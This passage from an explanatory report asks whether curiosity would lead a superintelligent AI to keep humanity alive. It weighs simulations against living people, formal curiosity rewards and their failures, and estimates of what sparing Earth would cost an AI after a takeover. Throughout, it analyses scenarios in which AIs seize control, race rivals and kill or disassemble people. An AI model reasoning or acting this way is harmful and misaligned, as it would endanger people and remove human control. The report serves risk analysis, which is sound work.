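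These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of how people think, but they might not matter to an agent that wants only predictions. They should matter if the agent plans to ask about unfamiliar situations, where a model that was right for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted people's opinions fairly well, but they were not good at predicting how the same people would play games for money.

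### Why the original might still be useful

Keeping the original lets an agent check the copy. Shiu and colleagues needed living flies to find out which of their predictions were right. *Connectomes*, a review of brain mapping, describes another prediction, made from a fly's wiring and confirmed by experiment, that eight particular neurons would affect its escape response. New data can also improve a model. Park and colleagues raised accuracy on the social survey to 75.2 per cent by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. An AI that had destroyed every living person could not collect those answers and might never notice its mistakes.

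But checking does not require many people. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 is enough for 1 point. These numbers are almost the same whether the population is a million or eight billion. Small samples can help with brains too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a few neurons can identify the real one.

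A sample is less useful for studying people with rare traits and large institutions. If one person in a million has some unusual ability, a group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. An AI also couldn't learn how a world economy works from 10,000 people on a space base. Checking models of individual psychology would therefore justify keeping a small group alive, but an AI would need a much larger population to check its models of whole societies.

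Another argument for preserving originals comes from *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose an AI simulates human history and the error doubles every month. If the error starts at a millionth of the size that would make the forecast useless, the forecast lasts about 20 months. Making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten months. Human history is probably chaotic in this sense, since a moment's delay can change which child a couple conceives. So even an excellent copy of humanity would soon stop matching the original.

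That matters to an AI that wants to know what these particular people will do. An AI that wants general patterns could run the simulation many times from slightly different starting points and study the range of results, as forecasters do with the weather. This would suit the AI in Turchin's argument about aliens better than watching the original, because one surviving humanity could provide only one more history.

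Fly brains show how different these two interests are. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares two flies and finds that their strong connections were largely the same, but the strength of individual connections varied a surprising amount. In a region used for learning, one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type as the other. A few brains may therefore be enough to learn what flies have in common, but nobody can learn everything about one fly by studying another.

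Repeated simulations have a serious weakness because they average out chance but not mistakes in the model. If simulated people react five times too strongly to an experiment, simulating a million of them will give a precise estimate of the effect that is five times too large. To discover the mistake, the AI would need some real people for comparison, though again perhaps not many.

The best argument for keeping humanity is that existing data doesn't contain its future. A model trained on old records of Native American ceremonies, for example, probably would not have predicted the spread of the peyote religion. People may keep inventing things that no simulation would produce, and an AI can't know in advance how much it would lose by preventing those inventions.

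An AI might still learn little from that future. Once a superintelligence existed, everything people did would happen in a world it controlled, so their future would be poor evidence about how biological species develop on their own. It might also regard human inventions as variations on what it already understood. Musk's argument therefore requires an AI with a lasting interest in what this particular humanity will do. For an AI interested only in what people are generally like, good simulations and a few thousand living people would probably be enough, if the simulations used less energy than the people they replaced.

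### Retired AI models

AI companies already decide what to keep of minds they have stopped using, if AI models count as minds. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anthropic promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and keep a report with the weights.

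Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that retiring models can harm users who value them, limit research, and create risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Scientific value is therefore one of several motives for keeping the weights. Another reason Anthropic gives is that keeping them lets it bring a model back later. It describes the promise as a small, low-cost first step.

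Keeping old models in service would be much more expensive than storing their files. Olle Häggström reports in *On model weight preservation* that, according to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of offering models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. So Anthropic stores the files and retires the models. An optimizer would likewise keep only a record of what it studies if the record gave it most of the benefit for a small fraction of the resources.

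A connectome leaves out much of what a brain does, but a copy of an AI model's weights is exact, and the company can run the same model again whenever it likes. But researchers can't study a model while its weights are only in storage. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retiring models interrupts ongoing and comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the promise to preserve weights as better than anything he has seen from other AI companies, but says much more needs to be done to preserve access.

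Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full process, which included an interview about its retirement.

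## Machines programmed to be curious

Whether an AI would lose interest in humanity depends on what its curiosity rewards, which programmers have to define exactly. They have been writing curious programs since 1990 and have tried several definitions. Under some, an agent eventually runs out of things to learn. Under another, it never runs out, but the static on a broken television would reward it more than people would.

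### A reward for compressing the past

Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote some of the first of these programs. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats learning as a kind of data compression. His agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for regularities that would let it describe the same data in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but anyone who knows it can leave out most of the detail when describing how apples and stones fall. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves:

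reward = length of the history using the old model − length of the same history using the new model

Suppose an agent watches a light for 1,000 seconds, and the light goes off every tenth second. At first the agent sees no pattern and needs one bit per second. Then it notices that the light is off about a tenth of the time, which allows a shorter code, and later it works out the exact rule. A second light goes on and off at random, with even odds. Counting the bits needed to state each rule, the rewards are roughly:

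| What the agent knows | Bits to describe 1,000 seconds | Reward for learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first light | 1,000 | None |
| It is off about a tenth of the time | 480 | 520 |
| It is off every tenth second | 40 | 440 |
| The same rule, after more watching | 40 | 0 |
| Everything there is to know about the random light | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent gets a reward from the first light only while it is learning to predict it, and gets none from the random light. Schmidhuber gives the examples of a dark room and a screen of white noise. An agent can predict the room perfectly and can't predict the noise at all, so it can't improve at predicting either and has no reason to watch them.

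The agent received 960 bits of reward in total from the first light, and no discovery could have raised that above the 1,000 bits the agent started with. The total reward from any fixed record is limited in this way, so satiation follows from the definition of the reward. Humanity could remain a source of reward only by continuing to produce new patterns that the agent could learn.

Schmidhuber's agent drops a subject if something else would be easier to compress, so it would study people, however complicated they are, only while they offered quicker discoveries than the alternatives. It also earns its reward from stored data, so a discovery about an extinct species earns as much reward as one about a living species. Schmidhuber tells designers to keep all the data they can. He suggests that 100,000 bits a second, about the data rate of a film, would be enough to record what a person sees,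 hears and feels. At that rate, a lifetime would take up about 40 terabytes.

### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber expects curiosity to make AIs take an interest in humans, at least at first. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that they would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilization. He repeated the forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, and added that once AIs understand life "they lose interest", as anybody does with things they understand. He thinks they will then be most interested in other AIs.

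The second half of this forecast also follows from Schmidhuber's theory. He still finds it reassuring, because he thinks people will enjoy "some sort of protection through lack of interest". He compares humans to frogs, which are still plentiful although people are much smarter than they are. But in the same answer he concedes that people have accidentally exterminated many species they did not know about. Lack of interest did not protect those species. An AI that lost interest in humans would lose its motive to preserve them but keep any use it had for their land.

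He is also optimistic because nearly all the solar system's energy and materials are away from the Earth, so he expects AIs to emigrate. That would make the Earth less worth taking whether or not the AIs were curious. He also expects trillions of AIs to compete with one another. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that people will give AIs many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and that which AIs multiply will depend on physical resources. A curious AI that left a planet alone to study it might lose the planet to one that was not curious.

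Eliezer Yudkowsky put a different objection to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares retell it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book. An agent rewarded for finding simple explanations could build devices that produce complicated data from a short "seed" number and then reveal the seed. Suppose each device prints a million binary digits from a 100-digit seed. The digits look random until the device reveals its seed, and then the agent can replace a million bits with little more than 100. Shakespeare's complete works run to roughly five million characters, or 40 million bits on an ordinary computer. Fifty of these devices would give the agent more reward than it could ever get by understanding Shakespeare.

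This is a good objection to the formula, and the problem it raises is worse for humanity than satiation. An agent that got bored with people would at least have studied them first, but this one could skip them altogether. A designer might try to rule out such devices, but would then have to define which discoveries count as real.

### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, used a simpler reward that grew as their predictions got worse. He assumed that an agent learns most where it makes the most mistakes. This assumption fails when the mistakes come from randomness, because practice can't remove them. Schmidhuber pointed this out in 1991 and began rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

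Rewards for prediction error are easy to program, though, and researchers kept using them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with only this reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal when a game ended. Even so, the better of two main versions outscored random play in about 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

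In *Breakout*, a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. An intact wall is easy to predict, but each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated, so the curious agent learned to demolish the wall. It also learned to stay alive, because losing its last life brought back the intact wall, which it had seen many times. Burda and colleagues remark that for such an agent, death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". Designers had built these games to reward exploration, which probably explains much of the agents' success. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than agents that played at random.

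To test the problem with randomness, the researchers used a maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the far room never found it, while one that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel at any time. Agents learned far more slowly with the television there, although some still reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

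An agent of this kind would seek out whatever was least predictable, and people are a poor source of randomness. The best simulations of American adults in the last section, for example, correctly predicted about 73 per cent of their answers to a survey, while nothing can predict a fair coin more than half the time. The agent might never lose interest in people, since nobody can predict them perfectly, but a screen of static would be less predictable than a person and much easier to maintain.

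### Agents that seek information

Laurent Orseau, then a computer scientist in Paris, designed a curious agent in 2011 that had the same weakness. He admits in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a replacement that does not treat noise as information. It seeks *information gain*, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the agent's uncertainty about the world before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards. If an agent thinks two theories equally likely, an experiment that shows which is true gains it one bit. Tossing a fair coin gains it nothing, because both theories give the same odds. In a simple simulated world with one tile that flashes at random, agents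 that seek surprise get stuck at the tile, while an agent that seeks information gain ignores it and explores the rest.

Orseau argues that such an agent can't cheat by manufacturing knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of agent would do with a box that lets them alter their own observations. The box defeats the purpose of three of them, including one that tries to predict correctly, but the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended. Yudkowsky's devices would also give it much less reward, because learning a seed of 100 digits can remove at most 100 bits of uncertainty, however many digits the device prints.

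This agent also avoids one of Mowshowitz's objections to Musk, that an AI could most easily settle the question of humanity's future by ending humanity. Doing so would let the agent be right about the future, but it wants to learn, and it would gain nothing from an outcome it had chosen itself.

However, ignoring noise could also mean ignoring most of what people do. Suppose the agent has worked out how likely a person is to make each choice, and regards the rest as chance. It would then be no more interested in which choice the person made than in how the coin landed. Musk expects an AI to want to see where humanity goes next, but this agent would care only as far as events could teach it more about the laws behind them. It would stay interested for longer if it believed hidden causes fixed every choice, because it could then learn something about those causes from each choice.

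Even then, its uncertainty might run out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews two designs that explore in the same way but also pursue other rewards. If an agent begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, as any agent with a finite list of theories does, it can gain only a finite amount of information. Both designs therefore explore less and less often.

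Information gain does not protect the thing under study, either. Imagine a living system from which an agent could learn 1,000 bits. Watching it reveals 10 bits a day. Dissecting it reveals 600 bits at once but destroys the evidence for the other 400. If a patient agent could choose what to watch for, it would spend 40 days collecting those 400 bits and then dissect the system for the rest. It would learn everything in 40 days, compared with 100 days by watching alone. If it had another project waiting that would yield 15 bits a day, it would dissect the system on the first day and lose the other 400 bits.

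Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps, which are situations it could never leave to learn more. This protects the agent's own opportunities to learn. But dissecting a system doesn't trap an agent that can go on to study something else.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more alarming result about agents that explore thoroughly. They consider an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any world that a computer could simulate, and they assume that no course of action would keep its rewards close to the maximum forever. To meet this guarantee, the agent has to keep trying everything. As a result, any given event will either happen or become something that the agent can no longer bring about. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers every event that would show up in the agent's observations, so it should cover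 human extinction too.

Nobody has to build an agent with such a strong guarantee, and the theorem gives no timescale. Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. Mentee asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor is a person, experiments that nobody would dare to try don't happen. Mentee is safer because of the mentor's caution, not because of its own curiosity.

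### Would a capable AI be curious at all?

All these designs depend on somebody making knowledge the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that an AI built for some other purpose would probably never come to want knowledge for its own sake. It would have to investigate things, but it could do so by estimating how much each piece of information would help it, using the calculation of information value described earlier in this report. They argue that such an AI would see as little point in a pill that made it feel curious as people would see in one that made them love opening car doors, since people open car doors to get into cars and loving the doors wouldn't help them get around.

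The obvious objection is that the value of some discoveries can't be known in advance. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find treasure that a calculating machine would have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the machine could notice how often idle investigations have turned up something valuable, and adopt a policy of looking into odd patches whenever that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well directed, since students often prefer stories about Thor to the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

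Schmidhuber partly agrees. He told the podcast that a general problem solver would find out for itself that it is good to be curious, and he wrote in a 2008 paper that the most powerful methods would discover curiosity automatically wherever it helped. In both cases, the curiosity is instrumental. He recommends building in the drive from the start mainly to save computing time, and says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

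Instrumental curiosity can still last a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy and a million years trying every plausible recipe, but then it would settle on the best one and never experiment again. An AI that studied humans to achieve something else could be just as thorough, and it too would have little reason to continue once it had its answer.

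Engineers can also deliberately design a machine to calculate how informative an experiment would be without being driven to gather the information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that uses information gain to suggest experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish competing theories. People then carry out or simulate the experiments. If the system works, science could get much of the benefit of a curious machine from one that doesn't want anything, including to keep its subjects alive.

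Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that an AI which starts out curious might well replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. Elsewhere in the same essay, they describe an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes and refuses to change itself into something that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that truly valued discovery would refuse to give it up, because it would then discover less. It might find a more efficient way to choose which discoveries to pursue, but it would still pursue them. So a great deal depends on whether training makes an AI curious in the first place.

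There is a decent case that training could make a model value investigation for its own sake. Evolution favoured animals that explored because exploring helped them survive and breed, but it produced people who also enjoy crosswords, which help with neither. Developers might accidentally get a similar result if they reward a model for investigating before it can work out how useful an investigation is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may end up valuing some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did, though they expect any such drives to differ from human ones.

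Language models also learn from human writing, much of it by people pursuing a question because they liked it. A model that learns to continue such writing has to reproduce their questions and their habit of following them up. Later training could strengthen that tendency, especially if the developer wants a curious model, as Musk does.

A model that writes like a curious person may not value knowledge. Asking it would provide little evidence, because it was trained on what curious people say about themselves. A better test would be to offer it information that could not affect any of its decisions and see what it would give up to get it. An agent that values knowledge only as a means to other goals should give up nothing. Even this test could mislead if the model had merely learned that people expect it to give something up.

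If training did produce something close to human curiosity, that would be better for humanity than any of the formal versions. People are curious about other people, and a mind that shared this interest would not be satisfied with static or number generators. But John Wesley Powell was curious about the peoples he studied and still advised Congress to move them off their land.

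## What preservation would cost a superintelligence

Settlers had a lot to gain from the land that Powell advised Congress to clear. An AI that could reach other stars would gain far less from taking the Earth, relative to everything else it could have. If preserving humanity required giving up almost nothing, even weak curiosity might justify it.

### Why delay is the main cost

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the rest of the planet would take even less. Keeping them only as *uploads* (simulated minds copied from their brains) might take a trillionth.

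For a superintelligence, the main disadvantage of keeping people alive would be delay. If it expanded its industry as fast as it could, it might boil the oceans or burn the biosphere for energy, so it would have to build more slowly to avoid killing people. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* what a spacefaring civilization loses by waiting. Space is expanding, so every year a few more galaxies move too far away to reach from here, even at the speed of light. The reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. An AI that waits a month therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever have. Delayed growth adds little to this loss, because the AI would go through the same stages of expansion a month later.

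The Earth's resources are worth almost nothing by comparison. The planet intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If each reachable galaxy has about 100 billion stars, the Sun is one of 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. On these figures, the AI would lose nearly 10²⁰ times as much by delaying a month as by leaving the Earth its sunlight forever.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave similar estimates in the comments on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by more like a month than a year. Soares had argued that an AI would burn the living world for fuel, recalling from an old calculation that a square metre of it holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. But if burning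 it all put the AI ten days ahead of schedule, the gain would be only about 5 parts in a trillion, which Christiano calls a rounding error next to the loss from delay.

Musk was therefore right that an AI would get very few extra robots by eliminating humanity. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, mainly because of conflict rather than because people are useful as raw material.

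### A small cost still needs a reason

Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect if it left a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, would lose the same share by giving a stranger $77, and he would not do so just because he could afford it. His fortune could cover about 2 billion expenses of that size, but there are far more than 2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

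Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. The Earth receives about 200,000 times that much power from the Sun.

Christiano and Greenblatt accept that an AI would need some reason to spare people, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely it is to have one. Christiano observes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. He sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI would not care about humans at all. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 per cent, while one commenter who agreed with the basic reasoning put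 it at no more than 15 per cent. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values in general.

Greenblatt gives two reasons an AI might keep people alive: it cares about them itself, or others who care will pay it to do so. None of the estimates above considers curiosity as a motive. An AI that wanted only information would have to expect to learn enough from living people to justify the delay.

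A superintelligence might not have to learn much from humanity to justify delaying its expansion. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or raised the chance of a successful launch by that much. If watching humanity for a year gave an AI slightly better odds against the aliens that Turchin describes, the AI would gain more than it lost by waiting. This is the best argument that information could be enough reason to preserve humanity, because so little information would be needed. But the AI should count only what it could not learn from a substitute, and some substitutes would let it start expanding at once.

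### Simulating everyone on the Earth's sunlight

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule of energy. If an AI collected all the Earth's sunlight and ran such chips on it, 8 billion simulated brains could each have:

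(1.7 × 10¹⁷ × 1.4 × 10¹²) ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Nobody knows whether that would be enough. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much computing a human brain would need at several levels of detail. A *spiking* model works like the fly simulation described earlier, with neurons that either fire or stay silent. An *electrophysiological* model divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the electrical activity in each. A *metabolic* model also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each compartment. The table compares the power needed to simulate 8 billion people with the sunlight Earth receives. Its last column uses the limit discussed below.

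| Level of detail | Operations per second for each brain | Power needed with H100 chips | Power needed at the estimated limit for today's chip technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 10¹⁸ | 1/30 of the sunlight | 1/100,000 of the sunlight |
| Electrophysiological | 10²² | 330 times the sunlight | 1/10 of the sunlight |
| Metabolic | 10²⁵ | 330,000 times the sunlight | 100 times the sunlight |

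If a spiking model were enough, an AI using current chips could simulate everyone and have most of the Earth's sunlight left over. If it needed an electrophysiological model, simulating everyone would take more power than leaving the sunlight to the people. Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates debatable, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

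Simulation would take less energy on better chips. If efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, a 330-fold improvement would take about 17 years, and an electrophysiological model would then use no more power than the Earth receives in sunlight. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that the technology in today's chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

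That limit is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic behind the H100 figure. If brain simulations needed 16-bit arithmetic, and its energy efficiency could also improve only 200-fold, an electrophysiological model of everyone would still take more power than the Earth receives in sunlight. Newer chips have not reduced the energy needed by much so far. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's 2026 chips can reach a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, but estimates that they reach only about 10¹² on real workloads.

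Better models could help as much as better chips. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a simplified model of a neuron, published in 2003, that reproduces more kinds of firing than a standard detailed model and needs 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200. An AI trying only to predict what people would say might not need to simulate neurons at all.

However, the Earth receives about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person, far more than a person needs to live. Nearly all of it goes into warming the planet and driving its weather. A spiking simulation on H100 chips would use about 700 kilowatts per person, while a living body uses only 100 watts. Even if an indoor farm needed 100 watts of power for every watt of food, a person in a sealed shelter would need only about 10 kilowatts. For now, a living person is by far the most energy-efficient way to find out what a person would do. An AI that wanted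 a few thousand people for checking its models might well keep real ones, since even 10,000 people in shelters would need only about 100 megawatts, much less than a large power station produces.

Energy matters much less than delay. An AI could freeze everyone's brains, expand at full speed and simulate them later, when it had many stars for power. An electrophysiological simulation of all 8 billion people would use less than a millionth of one star's output, and a metabolic simulation would use about 0.015 per cent. The AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion for a month. It would keep the living Earth only if frozen brains and later simulations left out something it valued more than what it would lose by the delay.

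### When a weak motive is not enough

These calculations assume a patient AI with no rivals. Greenblatt warns that a tiny motive will fail if the AI thinks it would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. The loss would reach about one part in a million if the AI discounted the future by only 0.001 per cent a year. At 5 per cent a year, the AI would lose 0.4 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, about 240 million times the loss to a perfectly patient AI. An impatient AI would also care little about distant galaxies, so the Earth would make up a much larger share of what it wanted. But Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also give an AI less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from humans.

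Rivalry between AIs might be more dangerous. Suppose that two equal AIs are each doubling their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, it ends up half as big as the other and gets a third of the universe instead of half. If they double only once a year, it still loses about 3 per cent of its share. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster could win one AI a much larger share without adding to the total. The AIs could avoid this loss by agreeing to slow down together, but they would have to trust each other, and at least one would have to want humans kept alive.

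Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead expects rivalry between AIs to help people. In his economic model, people can move from one AI's territory to another's, so each AI limits how much it takes from them to avoid losing their output. A single AI that rules everyone still leaves them enough to stay productive if it is patient. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares only about the short term.

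This works only if people produce something that an AI could not get more easily by using their land and energy differently. Yudkowsky makes this objection to arguments from trade in general, noting that horses went to glue factories once cars could do their work. Information about humanity's future might be an exception, since an AI can't take it before people have produced it. But people would find it hard to bargain with it, because they would give it away just by living where the AI could see them.

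Humans might also be a threat. Soares argues that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and that disassembling people would be easier than guarding against them forever. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Another suggested that an AI could confiscate the computer chips. These are good answers for an AI that has already won, but a weaker one might be unable to risk sparing people. If sparing them raised its chance of defeat by only one in a million, the expected loss would be about 60,000 times the loss from a month's delay. Greenblatt agrees that a very small motive to spare people would do little to prevent killing during a takeover.

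An AI that only wanted knowledge might also finish learning from humans, since many forms of curiosity fade as their subject becomes familiar. By then it might already have accepted the delay, so preserving humans would mean giving up only the Earth's matter and sunlight. A very slight remaining interest in humans could be enough reason to preserve them, unless the AI could learn more by using the same resources to study something else.

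Finally, an AI might never act on a tiny motive. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations rarely do a good job on very small priorities that need few resources and are unlike the rest of their work. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would slightly prefer to keep humans alive, know this, and never get around to it. A true optimizer would not neglect its preference this way, but real AI systems may not be true optimizers.

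### How much stronger care or trade would be

An AI that cared about people themselves would have no reason to replace them with records, and would not lose interest once it understood them. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that an AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep humans alive. An AI willing to give up exactly a thousandth would accept a one-in-a-million risk of defeat. It would also readily wait a month if it was patient, but not if it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year or if a rival was doubling its industry every month. Strong care might therefore not be enough in a close race.

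An AI that cared about something like humans could also fail to preserve humans as they are. Soares compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve nature but then change it to suit their own tastes, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals. He expects it to build an improved imitation of humanity. An AI that wanted to learn about this particular species would have less reason to build an imitation.

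Trade with others who care about humans could also give an AI reason to keep humans alive long after it had learned all it wanted from them. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. Its reason would last because the reward depends on what the aliens want. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Only a few of these trading partners would need to care about humans, since keeping humans alive would take so few of the AI's resources.

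But an impatient AI would not wait for payment from aliens it might not meet for millions of years. The aliens might also be satisfied with stored brain scans, which the AI could keep without slowing down. Trade would protect living people only if the aliens insisted on keeping them alive, and Soares doubts that they would choose humans over all the other things they could buy.

### When information alone would keep people alive

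For an AI that neither cared about people nor expected anyone to pay for them, information would be a sufficient reason to keep some of them alive only if all of these were true:

1. It wanted to know something that it could learn only from living people, and not from records, frozen brains or simulations.
2. That knowledge was worth more to it than any delay and anything else it could do with the same resources.
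3. It was patient, and had no rival that would gain from its delay.
4. It could keep people from threatening it without spoiling what it wanted to observe.
5. It kept finding new questions that only living people could answer.

The second condition is the easiest to meet, because a patient AI without rivals would give up so little by keeping people alive. The first and last are much harder, because they depend on how good simulations become and on what kind of curiosity the AI has. If any condition stopped holding, even after thousands of years, the AI would lose its reason to keep people alive.

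Even an AI that met all five might keep only a few thousand people in shelters, unless it wanted to study whole societies or how people live on the planet where they evolved. A commenter on Soares's post compared the AI to an alien that wanted as much information as possible from him. He thought the alien would at least stop him from interfering with its sensors, and might scan him destructively. He concluded that people would stay free only if the AI wanted to know how they behave with almost no restrictions and could not simulate them well enough to find out.
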